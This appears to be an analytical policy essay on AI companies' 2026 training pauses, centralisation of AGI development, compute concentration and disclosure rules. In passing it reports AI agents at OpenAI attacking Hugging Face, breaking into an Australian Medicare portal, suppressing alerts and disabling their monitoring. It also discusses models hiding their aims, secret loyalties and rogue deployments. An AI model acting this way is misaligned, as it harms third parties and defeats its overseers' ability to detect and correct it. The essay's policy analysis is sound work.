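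Accidents don't explain every delay. Anthropic said nothing had gone wrong before its November decision. Amodei also told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. But in September Amodei had argued that every frontier company should act as though the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, so an accident at one company may have helped slow another four months later.

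The effects of advocacy are hard to separate from those of incidents because each made the other more effective. Zvi writes that people were already debating the employees' letter when details of the attack alarmed many more. The letter had given them a proposal to support. Employees may also have more influence than outside campaigners. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He claims that after a few recruits do this, rivals nearly always take more interest in the practice. This is his account of his own company, and rivals may copy only the practices that require little sacrifice.

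The critic at Tech Trenches thinks that Anthropic gave up very little. It kept releasing products, and its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, though, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay. The same critic reports that Anthropic gave up more when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later said this had probably lost the company much of a lead of several months. OpenAI also described its September pause as costly. Both companies benefit from appearing to make sacrifices, so their statements alone don't establish how much they lost.

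The risk of losing ground to competitors seems to limit how long companies pause. Every halt to training was shorter than the few months that usually separate the leading American companies. These cases suggest that a bad incident can make a company stop and that advocates can influence what it does next, but neither has yet led a company to stop for long enough to lose its competitive position.

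A list of incidents, including those after which nobody paused, would show whether severity or publicity matters more in getting companies to pause. Internal documents showing that a company had planned its pause before an incident would be evidence that advocacy played a role, especially if companies where many employees signed the July letter had made more of these plans. To judge how much a pause cost a company, outsiders would need to know what happened to the chips it freed. A company that used them to serve paying customers lost less than one that left them idle or gave them to safety researchers. If Anthropic decides in January to extend its delay even though a rival has overtaken it, the view that companies pause only when they have little to lose will look much weaker.

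### How much time the pauses gained

The length of each pause sets an upper limit on the time gained, but other work continued.

| Pause | Longest delay to the work affected | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run | The rollout of GPT-6 Astra soon afterwards |
| Anthropic, August | Several weeks for riskier training environments | Other development, with a new model on 1 September |
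| OpenAI, September | 11 days | Security tests with AI agents |
| Anthropic, November to January | At least six weeks for pretraining | Smaller research projects |

These delays can't be added together, because they affected different companies. The field gains time only if the first company to reach dangerous AI gets there later. Suppose Anthropic would have got there first, and its other research makes up for half of its six-week delay. The field then gains three weeks if the nearest rival is at least three weeks behind, but only one week if the rival is one week behind. OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, or less than two weeks if half of its work continued. Amodei had hoped for a year or two, but a reasonable guess is that all the pauses together have gained one to three weeks, with about six as the upper limit unless Anthropic extends its delay.

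Three weeks give 600 safety researchers about 400 researcher-months of work. The staff transfers may contribute more. If 100 people at Anthropic work on safety instead of capabilities for a year, they contribute 1,200 person-months, though some of that is ordinary security work.

The same arithmetic gives a first estimate of what advocacy has achieved. Advocacy organisations have fewer than 80 staff, who put in at most 960 person-months a year, so their break-even delay is about 1.6 months, or seven weeks. A three-week delay falls well short of that, even if they deserve all the credit. But if a month now is already worth five ordinary ones, three weeks are worth about 2,000 researcher-months, about twice what the advocates put in. If they deserve only a quarter of the credit, they would have gained only about half of what they put in.

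## Whether fewer developers would be safer, and whether policy can change the number

A developer with no close rival could pause for longer than any company did in 2026, which is one reason to want fewer developers, but it would also have nobody to keep it in check. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weigh these effects of centralising Western AGI development in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They define centralising as merging all the American projects or closing all but the leading one, so that a single organisation trains the most advanced models. Regulating several companies doesn't count as centralising. They treat Western development as American because they assume AGI will come too soon for other Western countries to build it, and most of Google DeepMind's data centres are in the United States.

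### One Western project or several

A merger would end the commercial race between American companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. How much this would help depends on what would happen without a merger. Regulators might restrain the race anyway, and competition sometimes improves safety. Companies look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference. One critic doubted that customers would help much. Several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and many users, including the critic, switched to them because they were more capable.

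Pooling the companies' compute could lengthen the American lead over China and leave more time to slow down later. But it might also make the race worse, because China might merge its own projects in response or try to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan. Even with a longer lead, American leaders who had set up a project to beat China would find it politically hard to stop at the crucial moment.

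A single project would have more resources than any of the companies it replaced, and no rival with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone outside it would probably have weaker AI. It would be closer to the government too, because a president could be deeply involved in one project but not in five companies. The government could limit some of this by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, or by banning the project from political lobbying. But a later government could repeal such rules, and Davidson and Hadshar doubt the rules would restrain a project that already had enormous power.

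A single project would have fewer systems to secure and could use the government's best protection. It would also be a more valuable target, so serious attacks might come before its defences were ready. It might also have more people who could leak secrets. Three labs with 100 staff each have 300 people in total, while a national project in a hurry to beat China might hire 1,000. Davidson and Hadshar expect theft to become harder overall, but they think this would stop weaker thieves more than it would stop China, because China is very capable and would have more reason to try.

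They conclude that it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but guess that it would probably be bad because it would concentrate power. This guess depends partly on their estimate that misaligned AI has less than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe. Suppose centralising cuts that risk by a fifth but adds five percentage points to the risk of dictatorship. Centralising would then add more risk than it removes if the risk from misalignment starts at 10%, where a fifth is two points, but would remove more than it adds if that risk starts at 50%, where a fifth is ten points. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which fewer teams usually meant less risk, does not account for what the winner does with its power.

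### More attempts and more accidents

One critic compared building AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains safe and dangerous systems. More projects mean more draws, even if nobody is racing. If each project has an independent 5% chance of producing a catastrophe, one project carries a 5% risk and six carry 26%. The critic also thought that destroying or extorting humanity is easier than defending it, so a safe system built three months before a dangerous one would give little protection.

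The reply in defence of the paper was that one good project might save the rest. It could share a solution to alignment, or show convincingly that ordinary training produces AI that schemes for power. It could also develop AI safely and still make money, which would leave other companies without an excuse for not doing the same. The best number of projects then depends on whether one success is enough or one failure is fatal. Suppose each project has a 40% chance of solving alignment, independently of the others.

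| Number of projects | Chance of a good outcome if one success is enough | Chance if one failure is fatal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 16% |
| 5 | 92% | 1% |

Real projects share methods and staff, so they would often succeed or fail together. This moves every figure in the table towards 40%. The defender thought one success would matter more over the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world. In a later comment, they judged two projects probably better than one, and also better than six.

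The chance of theft adds up across projects in the same way as in the urn example. If a spy has a 50% chance of breaking into one well-defended project and a 33% chance of breaking into each of three others, the chance of breaking into at least one of the three is 70%. The defender expected the government to be able to protect between two and five projects to a high standard. If that protection cut the chance for each of the three to 10%, the chance of at least one break-in would fall to 27%.

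Another critic thought the paper had overlooked the most important effect of centralising, that it would greatly slow progress. The critic's example was nuclear fusion, where supporters of one large reactor design won most of the public money for decades and left little for alternatives. Others replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets and electronics anyway. AI has no such obvious wait. With several companies, the best-run one sets the pace, whereas a single project might be badly run. For people who want a slowdown, this is an argument for centralising. But bureaucracy would also slow safety work, and the delay would not be concentrated in the months that matter most.

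### How a small group could use AI to seize power

A general who wants to overthrow a government needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or warn someone. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on how AI companies use their own systems, argues that a small group with highly advanced AI could stage a coup with fewer conspirators. If AI runs weapons and government offices, the group only needs the AI to obey.

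Davidson and Hadshar use the term "secret loyalties" for a model's hidden biases towards its developers or a small circle of people. Suppose a company's leaders train such a loyalty into a model, and the government then uses it to run military drones and computer networks. The model passes its tests and works normally until the leaders need its loyalty. A rival company with experts and equally capable AI might discover the bias, and could offer the government a different model. If there is only one project, nobody outside it may be able to do either. But competition can also help such leaders, because they can use it as an excuse to skip internal checks.

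A company could also gain this kind of power without planning to, if a government came to depend on its AI for intelligence and military operations. People who do plan a coup have too few human helpers to check their AI, so they have to trust it, and a misaligned AI could use the opportunity to take power for itself.

A small lead could be enough for one developer to pull far ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that when growth keeps accelerating, a lead gets proportionally larger even if everyone follows the same growth path. Suppose B's economy starts at 1 and A's at 1.1, and each grows at an annual rate of 10% times its size. A is 1.2 times as large as B after five years, 1.8 times after eight and 11 times after nine, though B is never more than eleven months behind. A gap of a few months between developers could therefore matter far more during an intelligence explosion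 than it does now.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI improves fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. A private company is the least likely to reach this position, because its government has far more force and can take it over. A government-run project has no such authority above it, so only other countries could restrain it. Merging companies under a government therefore makes a corporate coup less likely, but removes much of the protection against a political one.

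### How concentrated AI development is

AI compute is concentrated in a few countries and companies. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

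Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute probably used under half between them. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than everyone else. If together they start with a fifth of the total and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, they will have about 80% within five years.

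By Epoch AI's measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Other estimates differ on the trend.

- The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that a US government testing centre placed DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind and found the gap widening, while an independent index showed it holding steady.
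- NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the best Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.
- Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of only 2.7% in performance from Stanford's AI Index, though a small difference in scores can still represent months of work.

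Rankings also change quickly. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). For open-weight models from any country, Epoch AI estimates that the lag since January 2026 has averaged four months, or eight points on its capabilities index. The index usually rises about 15 points a year, so eight points is more than six months of progress. An apparent two-month drop in the lag could therefore come from the choice of measure alone.

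### Export controls

American export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, have concentrated compute by country more clearly than any other policy. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

The effect on models is smaller. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as in the estimate Carlsmith uses, that disadvantage should put China nearly two years behind, yet Chinese models lag American ones by seven months on average. The comparison is rough because neither country uses all its chips for one model, and much American compute serves customers. Chinese developers may also have learned from American models. In September 2026, three US security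 agencies accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, training a model on another model's answers.

Smuggling has weakened the controls too. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of its compute. At the same rate of halving, losing that third would set China back by about five months, probably less, since this method already overstates the lag. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could increase the lag to as much as nine months. Time notes that relaxing the controls could quickly shrink the lag, because China already has plenty of energy to run more chips.

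China still has many AI developers despite export controls. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading frontier developers in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. So the controls have given the United States a larger share of compute without much reducing the number of organisations that would have to join a slowdown.

### Competition law, public compute and open models

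Competition law has had little visible effect on AI, though it should keep the number of developers up. Britain's competition authority decided in March 2025 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI didn't qualify for a merger investigation, and the five largest owners of compute have increased their share of it. The law may have discouraged the leading developers from merging, but that would be hard to observe. It is also poorly suited to rental agreements, which can make a developer dependent on a rival without a merger. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another, from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year.

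Economics may do more than law to preserve competition. Davidson and Hadshar point out that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue equally and each cover their costs. With five developers sharing equally, AGI would need to earn five times the training cost. Rising training costs therefore tend to reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one.

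Public compute has barely affected concentration. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equivalent to an H100. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Machines like Isambard-AI let academics do research they couldn't otherwise afford, but a government would need more than a hundred of them to match even the compute xAI had then. At the price Anthropic agreed to pay for compute, that would cost tens of billions of dollars a year.

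Open-weight models have given many more organisations access to strong AI. Cursor, an American company, built its coding model on a Chinese open-weight model and could charge much less than OpenAI and Anthropic. But few of these organisations could train a frontier model themselves, and anyone can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. The releases also seem to result more from company strategy than from government support, so they are weak evidence of what further support would achieve.

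Davidson and Hadshar suggest a more targeted rule, under which the leading developer would have to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the software. At the rates of growth given by MacAskill and Moorhouse, a tenfold increase takes nearly eleven months, and open-weight models are only about four months behind, so the rule would change little today. During an intelligence explosion, a tenfold increase might take weeks, and the rule could stop the leader from pulling far ahead.

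### An international project

No government has yet merged the leading companies into a national project. The White House accord of September 2026 gave its signatories common commitments but left them separate. Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, proposes going further in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He bases the plan on Intelsat, which several governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites together.

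The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with four countries important to chip production: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and the founders would ban frontier training outside it. Members would need permission for any training run above 10²⁷ operations, and inspectors would check that the resulting AI couldn't automate much AI research. China could join later. Countries that stayed out but obeyed the limit would get cheap access to some models, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use the AI against their sovereignty.

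The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model and what values to give it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders, so any four founders could block one. Without the requirement for founders' agreement, the United States could make major decisions alone if companies, which could buy shares but not vote, bought all of the 23% of shares on sale and only countries' shares counted. It would then hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, just over two thirds. MacAskill's draft treaty leaves this requirement out, so it would need correcting.

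Other safeguards are physical. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders took part. MacAskill proposes this only if it is technically feasible. The weights are least secure while the model is running, because whoever controls the computers may be able to copy them.

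The project would train models with perhaps three to ten times as much compute as companies would otherwise use. This would bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill accepts in return for a lead long enough to allow pauses of several months. He tentatively thinks an international project is the best feasible option, but worries that it would be bureaucratic and would concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies would. Making the project international is a better answer to the objection that one country could become a dictatorship than to the objection that the project would have no competitors.

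American leaders would have to share control of something they might be able to build alone. MacAskill thinks other countries could offer money and talented staff, or threaten to withhold chip-making equipment. He admits many of these threats look unlikely today, but expects them to become more credible if governments believe AGI is close. For now, the proposal is mainly useful as a plan governments could adopt if political opinion suddenly changed.

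### Changing the number or improving the governance

Davidson and Hadshar recommend working to make the outcome good whether there is one project or several, because they think the difference between good and bad versions of each is larger than the difference between one project and several. Suppose a single project has a 40% chance of a good outcome if badly governed and 70% if well governed, while several projects have 45% and 75%. An effort with a one-in-ten chance of securing good governance adds three percentage points, while one with the same chance of preventing a merger adds half a point. If there is a 40% chance that the merger would instead have helped by five points, the expected gain from trying to prevent it falls to a tenth of a point, one thirtieth of the gain from working on governance.

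The way AI projects are governed may also be easier to influence than the decision to centralise them. One commenter expected the president and a few close advisers to make that decision, then leave the details to officials who are easier to reach and have more time to hear arguments. Those details could matter a great deal. A single project could do only the basic training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies. If several developers remain, a central body could approve each large increase in capability. Cheaper security and tests for secret loyalties in AI models would be useful in either case, and both need technical research.

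But good governance depends on a competent government under either arrangement. Another commenter stopped weighing the benefits of an American project because they expected the Trump administration to appoint a leader who ignored the dangers. The number of developers still matters to anyone who expects bad governance, since several independent companies might at least limit one another's mistakes.

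A merger that takes the number of developers from two to one also deserves different treatment from one that takes it from six to five. It removes the last competitor able to expose misconduct, and a sole developer with a large enough lead could prevent anyone from reversing the merger. A government unsure how many developers it wants still has good reason to block that last merger, because it can allow it later if the evidence changes.

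## What secrecy hides, and whether disclosure can be required

Outsiders can count the leading AI developers and roughly estimate how many chips each one has. They know much less about what the developers' systems can do, what has gone wrong with them and how staff use them. A government that wanted to slow AI down, or to stop one company getting too far ahead, would need to know these things. But publishing everything would also help reckless developers and criminals, so the case for openness depends on what a company reveals.

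### Four kinds of information

| Information | Who gains from disclosure | Who might suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities and incidents | Governments, victims of incidents and people planning safety work | Users of software with flaws that nobody has fixed yet |
| Safety evidence, such as test results and monitoring records | Other developers and outside researchers | Few people, unless the details help someone get around safeguards |
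| Research methods | Rival developers and outside safety researchers | The leading developer, and everyone if a rival is reckless |
| Model weights | People who can't afford to train a model | Victims of misuse, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards |

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom judged several kinds of openness separately. Openness about safety techniques seemed to him "unambiguously good", as long as it didn't reveal too much else. He also thought outside scrutiny might help safety more than capabilities, because developers can more easily fool themselves about safety. They can see when a model fails to write working code, but an unsafe model may work well until it does harm.

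He thought openness about abilities would help governments and the public prepare, but might make rivals race harder. The race models in section four also had mixed results on whether openness makes rivals race harder.

He worried most about sharing science and source code. If every developer has the same algorithms, the leader won't be far enough ahead to pause and finish a safety mechanism, and a large group of close competitors probably includes one that would proceed without the mechanism.

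Publishing methods wouldn't necessarily spread control more widely either. Once developers share algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and a few American companies own most of the compute, so few organisations could build frontier AI even if more could examine how it works.

Bostrom thought openness about science did less harm while advanced AI was far off, because the knowledge would spread anyway before it mattered. A developer could start open and become secretive later, but nobody could rely on its early openness as a promise to share the benefits. Bostrom's argument for publishing methods is much weaker than it was in 2017, now that AI does some of the research at leading companies.

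### Building AI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo has argued since 2025 that building human-level AI in secret makes the developers more likely to lose control of it and makes a few people more likely to use it to take power.

The first danger grows because a secret project has only its own staff to find mistakes in its safety plan. In a July 2026 interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo warned that a misaligned AI might hide its aims until it no longer needed to. Ordinary testing might not reveal this in time, so it matters how many people can examine how a company trained the AI. Suppose each reviewer has an independent 10% chance of noticing a fatal flaw. Ten reviewers would then have a 65% chance of catching it between them, and fifty would have a 99.5% chance. Colleagues who share an employer and a deadline are not independent, so a small internal team would probably do worse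 than 65%.

The second danger grows because a company's leaders could decide in private what values to give a vast number of AIs. Kokotajlo compares openness about those values to the ingredient label on food. He also worries that AI companies are automating their own research before other jobs, which could leave the public using, and imagining, much weaker AI than the companies have.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined how this might happen in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. The paper defines internal deployment as making a system available only inside the organisation that developed it. A system that can replace AI researchers may be more useful to its developer for building the next system than for serving customers, and keeping it private also denies it to competitors. In 2025 there was little public evidence of a trend towards keeping systems private. OpenAI used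 GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and kept Voice Engine, a speech model, internal for over a year. It spent part of that year on safety research, so a long period of internal use isn't necessarily a bad sign.

Staff may also work with a more dangerous system than customers do. AI companies experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply even with harmful requests. An internal system might be able to read a company's secret code, write the code for its own successor and run it on the company's computers. If the company hasn't tested the system first, it may learn about a dangerous ability only when something goes wrong. OpenAI, for example, discovered its agents' message board only after the agents had attacked Hugging Face.

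*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that most legal duties begin when a company releases a system. After release, customers and journalists can find problems, and companies often fix them. If a system is used only inside the company, nobody outside sees its problems. By contrast, rules for biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides can apply long before a product reaches customers. After reviewing those rules, Apollo recommended that AI companies describe each advanced system and its safety measures to selected government agencies before staff start using it. This would give officials early warning without publishing anything useful to a rival.

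### What outside evaluators were able to ask

METR tried out a voluntary form of such scrutiny with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The companies also answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally.

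METR investigated whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have made it very hard to stop. Outsiders would have struggled to reach this conclusion from public models alone.

The terms still favoured the companies. No company could veto the report, but each could redact its own non-public information, or withdraw without anyone outside knowing. Suppose a quarter of companies have a serious weakness, and half of these withdraw while all the others stay. Only one in seven companies in the final report would have the weakness, so the industry would look safer than it was. METR also admitted that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant,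 partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. One reader commented that the evaluator needs this relationship more than the company does.

Ajeya Cotra of METR described the process in an essay for Planned Obsolescence. Her team had to show in advance that each question was obviously connected to misalignment. They could ask whether any model reasoned in a form people can't read, and all four companies said no. They couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, although the answer might have revealed problems they hadn't thought of. A friend of hers compared this to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door, without seeing the blueprints.

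Lawyers and communications staff then reviewed the answers, and the companies decided what to redact. For months, only a tiny group at METR could discuss all the evidence. When the group could talk to more people, those people raised many points the group had missed. During an earlier exercise inside Anthropic, one METR employee spent three weeks hiding the work's progress from his own manager.

### What full research transparency would change

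Cotra would prefer what the AI Futures Project calls total research transparency. Anyone could see roughly what AI researchers see, including training code and experimental results, and could run the same experiments. Model weights would stay secure even from the researchers, and customers' data would stay private.

If companies' records were open, outside scientists would no longer have to guess in advance which facts would matter, and they could discuss the evidence with anyone from the start. Rules would also be easier to enforce. For example, many companies say they try not to put too much training pressure on their models' chains of thought, since this could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Several have reported doing some of this training by accident. With open records, researchers at a rival company could spot the mistake and would have a strong incentive to point it out.

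Cotra concedes that this would destroy extremely valuable intellectual property and eliminate a large part of the United States' lead over China. She expects governments will probably have to settle for a narrower system based on outside auditors.

How much a leading developer would lose by publishing its methods depends on where its lead comes from. Suppose its methods are six months ahead of its rivals', and better methods triple what developers get from each chip every year. The leader then gets about 1.7 times as much from each chip, and publication would give every rival the same gain. A rival with a tenth of the chips would still be far behind, but one with nearly as many would almost catch up.

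Kokotajlo wants other companies and countries to catch up, because he thinks a few people should not control the most capable AI. He can accept the loss of a lead because his plan would also limit how fast anyone may develop AI. A company or country that opened its research alone would lose its lead without any such limit on its rivals. It could publish its methods a year late to keep its lead, but outsiders would then discover an unsafe practice long after the model was trained.

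Disclosure can also help people misuse AI. Telling the maintainers of common software that a model has found a flaw in it helps them fix it, but publishing the flaw before they have done so helps attackers. Companies can reduce this danger by telling the people affected first and the public later. Some details, such as how a model helped design a pathogen, should probably never become public. If companies publish descriptions of their monitoring systems, later models might learn from them which safeguards to evade (see section three).

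The security objection to disclosure is that each person who learns a secret is another person for a spy to bribe or hack. This is a strong argument for guarding model weights and, if keeping a lead matters, research methods. It gives a company much less reason to hide that its agents attacked somebody or disabled their own monitoring. A regulator with secure facilities could inspect sensitive methods privately, though they could still leak. The objections therefore count heavily against publishing methods but only slightly against disclosing abilities, incidents and most safety evidence.

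### What disclosure laws require

Existing laws mostly require developers to disclose the less sensitive kinds of information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a transparency report whenever they release a new frontier model. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the transparency report must summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks. Large developers must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

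This partly closes the gap that Apollo described, but the public doesn't see the assessments of internal use. Companies may also remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, and no outsider has to verify their claims. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is what Anthropic has agreed to pay its competitor xAI for about 35 minutes of computing power.

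New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. The Commission gained the power to fine them only in August 2026, so it has had little time to enforce these duties. They also apply mainly to models that companies put on the market. Apollo reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that "deploy" could often include internal use, though a court might read it more narrowly.

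California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* and Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Neither account mentions SB 53, so the case isn't clear evidence that California is enforcing its disclosure law, but it does show that a state can use older laws with heavier consequences. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky.

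Bonta says nobody knows the full extent of OpenAI's violations because the company hasn't been transparent. But he also relies on OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Other companies may conclude that publishing less is safer. A law requiring the same reports from every developer would weaken this incentive, because a company could no longer avoid trouble by keeping quiet.

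Employees can reveal what official reports leave out, but the law protects only some of them. SB 53, as passed, covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects what they tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues, but does not mention outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluations would be less informative, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

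### What became of the embedded evaluators

The outside evaluators that Amodei and Altman promised to admit in September 2026 were supposed to have access similar to an employee's. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) noted that this work had no uniform rules and that the companies had much more power than the evaluators.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator raised a conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group, and that Anthropic would pay for the work itself. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

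Anthropic later gave METR much of what Amodei had promised. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encouraged staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks. Anthropic can't block METR's reports. It may ask for redactions only in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified. One of these categories is model architecture, so some of the methods that improve Anthropic's models will probably stay secret.

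OpenAI offered less. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published on the day California sued it, named four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether the company's own tests detect deception and manipulation. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

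Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and none could read internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

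| Arrangement | People and time | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot at four companies | One-month assessment window | Could redact its own information or withdraw silently |
| METR at Anthropic | Six researchers | Can request redactions in a few categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

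Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's September promise. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits the findings. This is an improvement on METR's pilot, where readers might not have known that a company had withdrawn.

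Even good access doesn't guarantee a reliable answer. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative about untested settings. Evaluators who can study training records and everyday use have more evidence, but may still miss a model that hides its aims. No outside authority can make either company continue if the first reports embarrass it.

### The Medicare portal

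OpenAI's agents also broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI was late in telling the government. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions the break-in among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face attack. A disclosure rule ought to handle this case easily, because the government needed to know and telling it would not have revealed how to train a better model.

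SB 53 might not have helped. As passed, it counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured. It also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in at a website could fall outside both provisions. Even if it qualified, OpenAI would have had 15 days to tell an office in California and no duty under that law to tell Australia. Australia's own data-breach rules mainly bind the organisation that holds the data, so a break-in may go unreported if that organisation doesn't notice it.

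Embedded evaluators might eventually find such an incident in a company's records, but they publish after weeks or months, and their job isn't to warn victims. Total research transparency could let Australian officials search the records themselves, but it might also let criminals learn how to break into the site before anyone had repaired it.

A narrower rule would work better. A company that learns its AI has broken into somebody's systems could have three days to tell the victim privately, and longer to report publicly, after repairs. This seems practical, since OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by late October. The rule would still fail if the company didn't know what its agents had done. A deadline that starts on discovery also gives a careless company a reason not to look, so the law would have to require monitoring and complete records too.

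### Whether secrecy is easier to change than speed

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose some information about risk, but none of these laws limits how fast a company may improve its models. Disclosure is also easier for a company than slowing down. A company can report an incident or let in six evaluators without losing months to a competitor, and it doesn't have to wait for its rivals to do the same.

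Research methods are the exception, because governments could hardly impose total research transparency without the kind of agreement between rivals that a slowdown needs. Companies also seem to be voluntarily disclosing less about how they build their models. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, including about their training data and compute. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Some of the index's questions and companies changed, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but the scores are not evidence that openness will grow without pressure.

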